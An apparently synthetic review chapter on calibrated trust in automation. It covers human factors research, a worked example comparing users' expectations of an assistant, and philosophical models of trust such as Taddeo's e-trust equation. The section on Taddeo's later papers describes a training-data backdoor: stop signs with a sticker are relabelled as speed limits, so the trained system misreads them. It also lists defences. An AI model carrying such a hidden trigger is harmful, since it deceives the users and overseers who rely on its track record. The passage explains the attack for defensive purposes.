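# Calibrated Trust in Automation: Matching Reliance to Trustworthiness

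## What calibrated trust means and where the idea came from

Calibrated trust in automation is trust that matches what an automated system can do. A driver with calibrated trust lets the car keep its lane on a clear motorway and takes the wheel when snow covers the markings, because lane-keeping systems rely on painted lines. The idea comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field first applied it to autopilots, alarms and industrial plant controllers, and others have since applied it to AI systems that answer questions, write code or help with a diagnosis.

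In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) write that raising trust was once the priority because it encouraged people to adopt new technology, but they argue that excessive trust has since become a problem too. Whether more trust is good depends on the system. For that reason, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in their survey of 96 publications, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, excluded studies that raised or lowered trust without comparing it with the system's ability.

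### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance are distinct. A system's trustworthiness is the degree to which it can be expected to do a given kind of task as the user needs it done. This varies by task. For example, the same program may translate contracts well and poems badly. Trust is the user's attitude or expectation that the system will do the task. Reliance is what the user does, such as following the system's advice, delegating a task to it or leaving its output unchecked.

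The line between the system's side and the user's side is easy to draw. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, put it in terms of reliability, which is a property of the automation, and trust, which is a property of the human. The line between trust and reliance took more work. When Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, went through the existing definitions, they found that some writers treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to act, and others again as the exposed position a person ends up in after acting. They settled on an attitude, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", in a situation where the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Their reason was practical. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour will credit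 to trust whatever else changes behaviour, such as a heavy workload or an operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. (Philosophers dispute whether people can trust a machine at all or only rely on it. The working definition leaves that open.)

People can trust a tool and not use it. Lee and See give the case of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. A pilot might trust the flight computer but get a change of runway so late in the approach that reprogramming would take longer than flying the new approach by hand, so the pilot flies by hand. Lack of time can also lead people to use a tool they distrust. A lawyer who has caught a summarising tool dropping clauses might still rely on its summary when there are twenty minutes to get through three hundred pages before a hearing. Someone who saw only what these two people did would wrongly conclude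 that the lawyer trusts the automation and the pilot does not.

Researchers often make that mistake too. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI system's predictions. This count measures reliance, which depends on more than trust.

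### How the idea arose

Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise automatic systems, argued in 1975 that trust might shape how people deal with automation, as it shapes how they deal with each other. The question became pressing in the early 1980s, when computer-based decision aids spread. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that early studies found users following the advice of these aids even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. It also lists accidents, including a train crash near Baltimore, to which operators contributed by trusting information from their control systems too little.

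"Calibration" covers both failures, and Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, applied the term to decision aids in 1987. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of this research, counts hers as the first study explicitly about trust in automation. According to Beltrão and colleagues, Muir saw four ways for designers to improve calibration. They can make it easier for users to perceive how trustworthy a system is, help users adjust the standard by which they judge it, support users in dividing the work between themselves and the machine, and find and correct the particular part of a user's trust that is off. The advice about dividing the work concerns reliance more than trust, since even a perfect estimate of the machine is of little use if the controls don't let the operator act on it.

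Muir's later experiments, some of them with Moray, tested whether a model of trust between people also applied to machines. The model came from a study of close relationships, in which trust rests at first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. Kelly and colleagues report that the model did apply, and that when operators said they trusted a machine, they meant above all that they expected it to do its job properly. This supports defining trust in automation as an expectation about a task, at least for operators of simulated plants, who were the usual subjects of this early work.

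In 1994 John Lee and Moray described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capability, which is still the usual definition. The same year, in one of the first experiments on calibration, Bauhs and Cooke gave users of an expert system (a program that encodes specialists' rules) information about the system. Mehrotra and colleagues report that this brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice, showing a gap between trust and reliance.

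In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for neglecting or underusing it. Misuse leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse, they found, commonly starts with false alarms, which are more likely when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. For a hypothetical fault that occurs on one flight in a thousand, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds on one in a hundred healthy flights would give about ten false alarms for every true one. A crew would be right to doubt such an alarm, but might then ignore it when the fault is real. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge, and they held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

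### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee returned to the subject with Katrina See in 2004, in a review that most later work takes as its starting point. The review opens with failures of both kinds. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not step in while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for, according to the review, 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

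Lee and See's diagram of these failures has the automation's capability, which they also label trustworthiness, on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability along a diagonal that rises from the corner where both are low. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and Lee and See expect misuse there. The area below is distrust (other authors say undertrust), where trust falls short and disuse is likely. Very low trust can therefore fall on the diagonal if the system is very bad.

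In this scheme, trust is better calibrated the closer it is to the diagonal. Lee and See added two more measures of fit, because a person's trust can be close to the diagonal at one point even if they understand the system poorly.

Resolution, a concept from work by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman, is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. In the diagram, resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust, so the person's trust barely changes even when the system gets much better or much worse.

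Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Lee and See distinguish functional specificity from temporal specificity. A person with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode according to what it can do, while someone with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole machine. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the system's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the situation rather than a fault, while with low temporal specificity it follows only the long-run level of capability.

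Muir and Moray had earlier run an experiment in which functional specificity failed. They gave operators of a simulated plant a pump with a faulty display and a working control system. Kelly and colleagues report that distrust of the display spread to the pump's control system, but not to separate pumps of a similar kind. The operators were better at distinguishing between machines than between two functions of one machine. This should concern designers of assistants that do many different jobs through a single text box, though the experiment itself concerned pumps.

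Air traffic controllers in Europe came to accept and rely on short-term conflict alert, a program that warns of aircraft on converging paths, although they knew it had reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues concluded in a review that controllers will trust an imperfect tool if they understand its limits and can see its benefits. This is their interpretation of a survey, and nobody had tested it against controllers who did not know the limits. But it fits the idea of calibrated trust, since a person who knows where a tool fails can keep trusting it elsewhere.

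Lee and See also proposed a larger model of how trust develops, but most researchers who cite them do so for calibration, resolution and specificity, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025).

### An example with a hundred questions

A hypothetical example illustrates the three measures. An assistant answers 100 questions, 60 routine and 40 unusual. Users A and B could each answer the questions without the assistant, and they differ only in what they expect of it.

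| Questions | Assistant right | User alone right | User A expects | User B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 routine | 57 (95%) | 42 (70%) | 81% | 95% |
| 40 unusual | 24 (60%) | 30 (75%) | 81% | 60% |
| All 100 | 81 (81%) | 72 (72%) | 81% | 81% |

Both users correctly predict how many of the hundred answers will be right, so a researcher who asked only for that total would find no difference between them. But A underestimates the assistant's accuracy by 14 percentage points on routine questions and overestimates it by 21 on unusual ones. These errors cancel because there are more routine questions (60 × 14 = 40 × 21). On Lee and See's diagram, B's two points lie on the diagonal, while A has one point below it and one above it, at the same height. A's trust has the poorest resolution possible because it stays the same while the assistant's capability varies by 35 points.

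But good resolution does not guarantee good calibration. Someone who expected 85% on routine questions and 50% on unusual ones would be right about the 35-point difference but still 10 points too low on both kinds.

As the column for the user alone shows, the user is right more often than the assistant on unusual questions, 75% against 60%. B can see that and knows to be careful there. A compares 81% with 75% and finds no reason to hesitate. According to *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, a study of a neural-network aid that helps pilots deal with icing, performance often breaks down after decision aids are introduced, partly because operators learn only the system's overall reliability and can't use that figure to decide case by case whether to follow its advice.

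A's overall expectation also becomes inaccurate when the mix of questions changes. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes calibration as whether trust tracks capability under the conditions users actually meet. Suppose the mix changes to 20 routine questions and 80 unusual ones. The assistant is as accurate as before on each kind, but it now gets 19 and 48 right, 67 in all. A still expects 81. B's two expectations still hold and give 67 without any new learning.

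Researchers disagree about whether trust only has to match a system's trustworthiness or must also be caused by it. By Lee and See's definition, a user who guessed 81% without seeing the assistant work would count as calibrated for the set as a whole. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* reports a stricter standard, on which trust is appropriate, calibrated or warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. That user would not meet the stricter standard, because they would have guessed 81% for a worse assistant too. The stricter standard is closer to what one wants from a user in the long run, but it is harder to establish because a researcher has to vary the system's trustworthiness and see whether people's trust changes. In the chapters that follow, trust calibration means the correspondence between trust and trustworthiness, whatever produced it.

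A user's feeling that their trust matches the system does not show that it is calibrated by either standard. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how the system performs. The study had no such evidence, so it asked participants whether their trust matched the system, a question User A could sincerely answer yes to.

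### Trust calibration and a model's confidence

In machine learning, "calibration" usually refers to how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% likely are correct. This is a property of the model that one can measure without a user, whereas trust calibration always involves a person.

A system's confidence can be well calibrated when a user's trust is not, and vice versa. Suppose the assistant in the example marked every answer as 99% certain. Its confidence would be poorly calibrated, since only 81 of the 100 answers were right. But user B, who has learned from experience where it fails, would still correctly expect 95% accuracy on routine questions and 60% on unusual ones. Now suppose the assistant marked routine answers as 95% certain and unusual ones as 60%. Its confidence would match its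 accuracy on both kinds of question, but a user who ignored the numbers and expected 90% accuracy throughout would overtrust it by 30 points on the unusual ones.

Confidence figures can also be well calibrated but uninformative. An assistant that marked all hundred answers as 81% certain would pass the standard test, since 81 of them are right. Anyone who believed its figures would have the same expectations as user A.

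## Taddeo's account of e-trust

Calibration compares a person's trust with a system's trustworthiness, so a theory of calibration must treat both as matters of degree. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023), in *How much do you trust me?*, point out that philosophers have mostly treated trust as something a person either has or lacks. Of the five formal accounts they compare, including their own, only Mariarosaria Taddeo's covers both trust and trustworthiness.

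Taddeo, a philosopher who works on digital ethics, surveyed twenty years of theories of trust in *Defining Trust and E-Trust* (2009) and set out her own account a year later in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*. Earlier writers had described trust as an estimate of probability, a relationship resting on ethical norms, or an attitude. Taddeo objected that they all looked only at the beliefs of the trustor (the party that trusts) and did not explain why it decides to trust or how trusting then changes its behaviour.

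E-trust is trust in digital settings. Taddeo and Floridi (2010), in *The case for e-trust*, apply the term to people as well as machines, but Taddeo's model begins with artificial agents alone, such as programs that trade with each other on a network. People decide to trust for economic, psychological and other reasons that vary with the circumstances. She argues that a program's criteria for trusting are known exactly, because a designer set either the criteria or the rules by which the program learns them. She also assumes that the agents are perfectly rational, with consistent preferences and no feelings.

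### A success ratio and a threshold

An agent assesses a potential trustee (the party it might trust) by dividing the trustee's successful actions by all the actions the trustee has performed towards a similar goal. A booking program that has completed 950 of 1,000 bookings has a ratio of 0.95. The agent counts the trustee as trustworthy only if this ratio is above a threshold.

A designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can derive it from the average performance in their system. Either way, it has a minimum that depends on the risk and advantage of the trustor doing the job itself, because a rational agent would not delegate a job to another agent that brings more risk and no more benefit.

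The assistant with the hundred questions meets this minimum on routine questions, where it does better than the user alone, but not on unusual ones. If the user judged all the questions together, the assistant would seem fit for all of them. Taddeo prevents this mistake by tying the ratio to one kind of goal. In her example, an agent can be trustworthy for collecting data about someone's recent purchases and untrustworthy for keeping those data private. Lee and See call this functional specificity and treat it as something the user achieves, whereas Taddeo's model makes it part of what trustworthiness means.

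She also puts the threshold above the average performance of the agents in the system, arguing that agents want the help that best serves their goals. This is harder to defend. If every agent succeeds 95% of the time, the average is also 95% and no agent exceeds it, so a trustor that succeeds only 70% of the time alone has nobody to trust. Comparing agents helps a trustor choose between candidates, but it doesn't show whether a candidate is good enough.

 

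In Taddeo's account, an agent with no record is not trusted. Two agents may still deal with each other, as Crusoe and Friday did at first, and trust can follow if the results are good. One objection is that many dealings on a network happen only once, so the parties never build up a history. Taddeo replies that the record covers the trustee's past dealings with any agent, not only with the one now deciding whether to trust it, and that any agent in the system can consult it. She cites Web of Trust, a service that pooled users' ratings of websites so that first-time visitors could check a site.

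Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo (2010), in *The Case of Online Trust*, defend the same point against critics who thought that trust needs physical contact or certainty about who the other party is. In the paper's example, a rice seller and a customer at the end of the 18th century know each other only by letter. After years of good dealings, the seller ships before payment and the customer pays without checking the rice. A track record still needs a lasting identity, which is a difficulty for AI systems that their makers keep changing.

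### Trust as a property of a relation

Suppose a buyer A purchases a good g from a seller B. Taddeo writes this purchase as P(A, B, g), or as T(P(A, B, g)) if it occurs with trust. T is a second-order property, meaning a property of the relation between the two agents rather than another relation between them. It changes how the purchase goes, because without trust the buyer has to spend time looking up the seller's reliability before buying.

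In Taddeo's definition, a trustor has a goal, chooses to reach it through the trustee's action, and rationally selects the trustee because of its trustworthiness. Their relation then minimises the trustor's effort and commitment, and Taddeo calls this property of the relation e-trust. The trustor saves effort by not performing the action itself, and saves more by not supervising the trustee.

The usual alternative treats the purchase P(A, B, g) and trust T(A, B) as two separate relations. Taddeo rejects it because T(A, B) mentions no task. The buyer would therefore trust the seller with every task, including keeping the whole system secure as well as selling honestly. She says that trusting an eBay seller would then mean trusting that person to be a good lawyer or astronaut. A defender might answer that A trusts B to be an honest seller in general. Taddeo accepts that this happens, but she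 describes it as trust that ranges over all the sales between A and B, which fits her own definition.

Taddeo's argument works against a two-place relation, but not against a three-place one, in which A trusts B with respect to g, because that also includes the task. The better reason for her formulation is that it draws attention to how trust affects a transaction, which she goes on to measure.

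### The equation

The more an agent trusts, on this account, the less it spends on achieving its goal and supervising the trustee. Time and energy are countable, so Taddeo proposes to work out the level of trust from the resources used:

y = (1 − 2x)³

The level of resources, x, runs from 0 to 1, and the level of e-trust, y, from 1 down to −1. Taddeo doesn't say what x is a fraction of. It can naturally be read as a fraction of the effort the trustor would need to do the whole job itself, since she describes extreme distrust as supervision that ends in replacing the trustee. Someone who spends 10 minutes checking a job that would take them 40 minutes to do would then have an x of 0.25.

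Taddeo allows other odd powers in place of the cube. (An even power would not do, because it would turn the −1 at the far end into 1, so that the heaviest supervision counted as complete trust.) The values for three powers are:

| Resources used, x | Power 1 | Power 3 | Power 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
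| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Positive values of T indicate trust, zero is neutral, and negative values indicate distrust. With the cube, a person who checks for 10 of the 40 minutes trusts slightly, at 0.125, and one who checks for 30 distrusts slightly, at −0.125. Distrust here means delegating and then watching closely. If one agent distrusts another so much that it refuses to deal with it, T does not apply, because there is no relation for it to qualify.

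The curve is steep at its ends and almost flat in the middle. In the 40-minute job, the first 4 minutes of checking lower trust from 1 to about 0.51, whereas going from 16 minutes to 24 lowers it only from 0.008 to −0.008. Taddeo gives no evidence that trust behaves like this. She appeals to the minimax rule from decision theory, under which an agent minimizes its worst possible loss, but that rule doesn't imply a cubic curve. Any curve that falls from 1 to −1 would express her principle equally well.

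The power stands for the influence of other factors, such as the context and the urgency of the task, and Taddeo reads a higher power as a friendlier context. Her reasoning is sensible, since agents have less need to supervise where there is little danger, so the same amount of supervision there is a sign of lower trust. The equation gives this result at x = 0.25, where trust falls from 0.125 to 0.031 when the power rises from 3 to 5. But at x = 0.75 the value rises from −0.125 to −0.031, so heavy supervision indicates less distrust in a friendly context than in a dangerous one, when by her own reasoning it should indicate more. A higher power moves every value between the endpoints towards neutral, which matches her reading only where trust is positive.

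A different curve, y = 1 − 2x^q, would do what she wants, with a smaller q for a friendlier context. When q goes from 1 to 0.5, the level at x = 0.25 falls from 0.5 to 0, and at x = 0.75 it falls from −0.5 to about −0.73. The neutral point also moves, which seems right, because an amount of checking that is unremarkable in a dangerous place looks suspicious in a safe one.

### Whether a level of trust is deserved

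Taddeo's model is useful for a theory of calibration because it includes two graded measures, a success ratio for the trustee and a level of trust for the relation. But only the threshold links them. The success ratio doesn't appear in the equation, so we can't use the equation to judge whether a level of trust is deserved.

A user who accepts all of the assistant's answers unchecked has an x of 0 and a y of 1, both on routine questions, where the assistant is right 95% of the time, and on unusual ones, where it is right 60% of the time. The threshold separates these cases, but it gives only a yes or a no. If the user alone would be right 70% of the time, an assistant that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time both pass. A user who spends a quarter of the full effort checking each of them has a trust level of 0.125 in both, and nothing in the model shows whether that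 is too much trust in the first or too little in the second.

Rescaling the success ratio so that it also runs from −1 to 1, and then subtracting, would not work, because a ratio of 0.5 would always deserve neutral trust, whether the trustor alone would succeed nine times in ten or one time in ten. The model lacks a rule that gives the right amount of supervision for each degree of trustworthiness. Such a rule would have to account for how much harm errors do and how many of them checking catches.

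The threshold is also in tension with the idea that trust comes in degrees. Taddeo calls trustworthiness the guarantee that the trustee will act as expected "without any supervision". Her rational agents should therefore not supervise a trustee that meets the threshold, which puts trust at 1, and should not trust one that doesn't. It is hard to see when such an agent would have an intermediate trust level such as 0.125.

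The equation also measures behaviour, which Lee and See warn can have causes other than trust. The lawyer who distrusts a summarising tool but has no time to check it would score 1. Taddeo meant the exponent to allow for urgency, but it can't change this score because 1 raised to any power is still 1. This is a serious weakness when the equation is applied to people. Mistaking reliance for trust is easier to avoid with artificial agents, since an observer can look up the criteria by which they decide.

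### The careful and the gullible bank customer

Taddeo extends her account to people using the example of two customers who let a bank pay their bills automatically. R, who is rational, has read reviews, had a good impression of an employee she met, and seen that the bank has paid every bill so far. G, who is gullible, picked a bank indiscriminately and would rather run a high risk than think about whether it is any good. Both delegate the task without supervising it. They differ in how they assessed the bank and in what they gain from trusting it, which for G is mostly not having to care.

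To cover both, Taddeo makes the definition more abstract. The trustor needs only to consider the trustee trustworthy, rather than select it rationally on the basis of its trustworthiness, and the benefit becomes some advantage to the trustor instead of the least possible effort. She compares the general definition to a city map seen with the naked eye, which might show any city, and a more specific one to the same map under a magnifying glass, which fits only one. The general definition does not specify the criteria and benefits, which depend on the case.

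Turilli and colleagues describe how people might settle what the account leaves open. A person may judge trustworthiness by feelings, social habits or religious beliefs, and may accept more or less risk depending on what protection there is against betrayal. Once the person judges the other party trustworthy, they trust in the same way as the ideal agent does.

The general definition allows for misplaced trust, because the trustor only has to *consider* the trustee trustworthy. G still trusts his bank even if it loses every second payment. (This requires reading "advantage" as the trouble he saves himself, since the outcome doesn't benefit him. It is also a stretch to say that G considers the bank trustworthy when he has avoided asking whether it is.) Allowing for misplaced trust makes the definition more useful for calibration, because if all trust were deserved, there would be no mismatch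 to measure.

But the wider definition weakens the link to trustworthiness further. Suppose R and G happen to use the same good bank. Neither supervises it, so the equation puts their trust at 1, which fits the bank's trustworthiness in both cases. If the bank got worse, missed payments would give R a reason to lower her trust, because it rests partly on the bills the bank has paid. G never based his trust on the bank's performance. Only R comes near the stricter standard of calibration, which requires trustworthiness to cause the trust.

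Some philosophers would object to extending the concept of trust to technology. Taddeo's editorial *Trust in Technology* summarises two such positions. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes argue that trustworthy technology would differ significantly from trust between people, and Pitt argues that trust in technology is trust in the people who design and build it. *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?* (Durante, 2010) sets out the hypothesis that only reliance applies to artificial agents, because trust requires a human relation. These objections concern the word "trust" more than the measurement of calibration. Whether or not G's attitude to an automatic payment system is called trust, we can still ask how well it matches the system's record.

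### Criticisms by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò

Loi and colleagues regard Taddeo's model as the forerunner of their own, in which trust also falls as monitoring rises, but they find three faults with it. They say she doesn't explain how trust can be a pure number when monitoring and belief are measured so differently. They call her threshold for the probability of success ad hoc. They also object that her model includes the probability of success but not its value to the trustor.

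The complaint about units can be partly answered. If x is the checking time divided by the time the whole job would take, the minutes cancel and x should be a pure number. Taddeo doesn't say this, however. The answer also works only because her equation leaves out belief, and that omission is why the equation can't show whether trust is deserved.

The criticism of the threshold is right about the part that depends on the average but less fair about the floor, since it isn't arbitrary to ask that a trustee do better than the trustor would alone. The floor also includes something like utilities, because Taddeo says it accounts for both the risk and the advantage of acting alone. But she gives no formula for it, and the equation leaves out gains and losses. Suppose a program is right 98% of the time at both booking restaurants and filling in tax returns. A user who doesn't check the bookings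 but puts half the full effort into checking the returns has a trust level of 1 for the first task and 0 for the second. Yet the user may expect the same accuracy in both and have more to lose from a mistake on the tax return.

Loi and colleagues also describe a case that counts against Taddeo's equation, though they don't direct it at her. Some trustees are so bad at taking in corrections that supervising them is a waste of effort. A trustor might still give such a trustee simple tasks and leave it alone, because it is not trustworthy enough to be worth supervising. Under Taddeo's equation, this would be complete trust.

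### Taddeo's later papers

In *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly* (2017), Taddeo restated the general definition and asked how much trust is right. With too little trust, people spend their time controlling how others do their jobs and neglect their own. Too much may lead to no control or coordination at all. The right level depends on the society, the tasks people delegate and the technology.

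By then, Taddeo worried mainly about excessive trust. She writes that people "trust and forget" a technology, thinking about it again only when something goes badly wrong. Her example is COMPAS, software used in the United States to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She cites ProPublica's finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend over two years, COMPAS misclassified 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. A single success ratio for all defendants would not reveal this disparity, so the example also shows how much her earlier measure depends on how one divides the record.

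Taddeo thinks on-screen warnings can help, but only with particular problems in particular products. In the longer run she wants rules that require transparency, human oversight and clear liability. She also looks beyond product design because she thinks what counts as correct trust depends on how people design their society, for example as an open and tolerant one, and not on how they design the technology. This standard differs from calibration, since a system could be as accurate as its users expect and still violate someone's rights.

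Two years later, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argued in *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* that trust in AI for cybersecurity is unwarranted. They define trust as delegation with little or no control over how the trustee does the task, and reliance as delegation with some control, including the power to stop it. Human factors researchers would call both reliance. Trustworthiness is now defined as a prediction based on past behaviour, together with a measure of the risk if the prediction fails. Trust is unjustified when the probability of the expected behaviour is too low or nobody can assess it.

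Taddeo and her co-authors think nobody can assess the trustworthiness of AI in cybersecurity. An attacker who tampers with a system's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. In one study, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed limit signs. The system then misread stop signs that carried the sticker. Such a system behaves as expected until the trigger appears, so its success ratio stays high. Testing can't rule out a backdoor either, because there are too many possible inputs to try.

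Taddeo and colleagues recommend developing these systems in house, training them against simulated attacks, and monitoring them constantly against a clone kept in a controlled environment, so that any divergence raises an alert. They don't conclude that people should stop using these systems, and a later chapter, *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021), discusses how to rely on AI where trust isn't justified but use is still beneficial.

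Taddeo's idea of trust as delegation without supervision, based on an assessment of trustworthiness, hardly changed over this decade, but her view of the evidence did. In 2010 she compared a good record to the founding date under a firm's name, which is offered as a guarantee of future work. By 2019 she held that a good record gives no such guarantee for AI under attack. She had also started with artificial agents because their criteria were fully known, whereas the later paper gives their lack of transparency as a reason not to trust them. Degrees of trust also became less prominent. Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2019 paper uses the equation, and the 2019 paper distinguishes trust from controlled reliance, with the practical question being how much control a task needs.

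## Other accounts on which trust comes in degrees

Taddeo works out the level of trust from the effort a trustor spends on a task and on supervising it. Other writers agree that trust comes in degrees but measure something else, such as how likely the trustor thinks success is or how sure the trustor is that the trustee deserves trust. A researcher has to choose one of these quantities before comparing a person's trust with a system's trustworthiness.

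### Trust as a probability

In 1988 the sociologist Diego Gambetta described trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning how likely one party thinks another is to perform a particular action. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes two conditions Gambetta attached. The trustor makes the estimate before being able to monitor the action, and the action affects what the trustor does.

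Gambetta also tied trust to a threshold. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes his claim that calling someone trustworthy implies that the probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them. The decision to cooperate is therefore a yes or a no, even though the probability comes in degrees. Someone who thinks a courier is 90% likely to deliver might use it to send a birthday card but not a passport, because sending a passport requires more trust.

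This measure suits calibration because expected and actual success rates are on the same scale. In the example with a hundred questions, user A's 81% and user B's 95% and 60% were levels of trust in Gambetta's sense, so we could subtract the assistant's accuracy from them.

The economist Oliver Williamson objected that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing to an analysis of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would then add nothing, but they deny that trust is only a probability. In one of their examples, an anxious father wants to know whether his daughter is safe with the boy accompanying her. He asks his son, who goes to the same school as the boy, about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, because he needs something on which to base an estimate.

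Williamson's objection does little to undermine calibration, since a researcher can measure an expectation whether or not the word "trust" is redundant. But the father's questions point to a limitation. We can know that user A's expectations are 21 points too high on unusual questions without knowing whether A overrates the assistant's knowledge or underrates the difficulty of the questions, and the two mistakes need different corrections.

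### Trust as a product of beliefs

Castelfranchi and Falcone, who study cognition at Italy's National Research Council, therefore break the probability into parts. On their account, a trustor has beliefs about whether the trustee is able to do the task, whether it is willing, and whether the circumstances allow it. Each belief gets a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the trustor holds it, and the degree of trust is their product:

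degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Willingness is itself a product of two beliefs, that the trustee intends to do the task and that it will persist. Multiplying beliefs assumes that they are independent.

The trustor then compares the result with a threshold. In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi give 0.95 as an example of strong trust and 0.6, with a threshold of 0.55, as an example of trust that is just sufficient. The product rule makes these levels hard to reach. Three beliefs held at 0.85 give 0.61, which passes the 0.55 threshold, but three held at 0.8 give 0.51, which doesn't. Reaching 0.95 would require holding each of the three beliefs at about 0.98.

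The threshold depends on the trustor, since a prudent person sets it higher than a reckless one. The 2000 paper adds a separate limit on acceptable damage. A trustor may refuse to delegate because the loss would be intolerable, however unlikely failure is.

The account doesn't require the trustee to have a mind. For a machine, the belief that the trustee is willing is replaced by the belief that it will in fact do what the trustor needs. A chatbot might be able to translate a contract but sometimes return a summary instead. Its user would have reason to be confident that it can translate the contract, but less confident that it will.

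The parts matter because two trustees can have the same total degree of trust for different reasons. Suppose a user's trust is 0.6 both for an excellent transcription program given a noisy recording and for a mediocre one given a clear recording. A better microphone would help in the first case and a better program in the second. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people might delegate in one such case and refuse in the other, although the overall risk is the same.

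Their formula can't represent that last point, because it multiplies the parts into one number, and equal numbers always fall on the same side of a single threshold. *Transitivity in Trust* has a looser rule, which allows the degree of trust to be any function that preserves the order of the beliefs. Such a function could give ability more weight than circumstances. But the result would no longer be a probability, so we couldn't compare it directly with a success rate.

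Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish three things people mean by "too much trust". The trustor may gather more evidence in the trustee's favour than the decision requires, which they regard as excessive prudence. The trustor may rate the trustee more highly than it deserves, or may rate it correctly but accept too much risk. Only the second is overtrust in Lee and See's sense. More accurate information about the system would change nothing in the third case, because the trustor's estimate is already right.

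Trust also doesn't pass automatically from one person to another. In Taddeo's account, every agent in a system can consult a trustee's record, but people often rely on someone else's opinion instead. In an example from Falcone and Castelfranchi, X trusts Y as a doctor, and Y trusts Z as a mechanic. X has reason to trust Z only if X thinks Y is a good judge of mechanics. Even then, Z may do careful work for Y out of friendship and have no such reason to do it for X. Someone who adopts a coding assistant on a colleague's recommendation has less reason to worry about favouritism, but still depends on the colleague's judgement and on using the assistant for similar work.

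### Trust in layers

*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) separates what a trustor believes from what the trustor is willing to do. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on a trustee without control, meaning without gathering or processing further information about its reliability. It requires no belief about the trustee. A trustee is trustworthy if it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it in this way, and reflective trust is the belief that it has them. Paradigmatic trust combines simple and reflective trust.

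| | Believes the trustee is trustworthy | Does not believe this |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely without control | Paradigmatic trust | Simple trust only |
| Not willing to rely without control | Reflective trust only | No trust |

The authors call the two mixed cases deviant. In their example of reflective trust without simple trust, two colleagues come from countries that have been at war. Each concludes from their work together that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion.

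As an example of simple trust without the belief that a system is trustworthy, they imagine Diana, a data scientist who helped build a prediction system for a company. She has paradigmatic trust in its predictions because she understands how it produces them. But she doesn't know enough about the business to judge whether the system will serve the company's goals, and she may rely on it for that purpose without believing that it is trustworthy. They suggest, as a psychological hypothesis, that some ordinary users rely on AI products this way for everything.

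Despite the word "incrementally" in the title, only one layer of trust in this account comes in degrees. Simple trust is either present or absent. Reflective trust varies with the trustor's confidence that the trustee is trustworthy, which Ferrario and colleagues link to Gambetta's definition. But this confidence differs from the probability that the trustee will perform a given task correctly. After thousands of routine questions, a user might expect an assistant to get 95% of answers right and be 99% sure that it is good enough to use unchecked. After ten questions, the same user might also expect 95% but be only 60% sure.

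So we can't calibrate reflective trust by comparing it with a success rate. We would have to take many systems that people were, say, 80% sure about and find out whether about 80% of them deserved to be used without control. This is harder, and it doesn't show whether a user knows how often a particular system fails.

### The intensity of trust

Four years later, Loi and the same two colleagues proposed a single scale that combines belief with monitoring. They keep Taddeo's idea that trust falls as monitoring rises, but add what the trustor expects to gain. Their measure has three components.

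The first is reliance, in which X relies on Y for a goal they share, thinks success is possible, and believes that success depends partly on Y's properties. Each episode of reliance is limited in time and has its own level of trust, so a long working relationship is a series of episodes.

Monitoring, m, is the monetary value of the checking and correcting that X plans when the episode begins. It excludes vetting candidates beforehand and any checks X adds after bad news.

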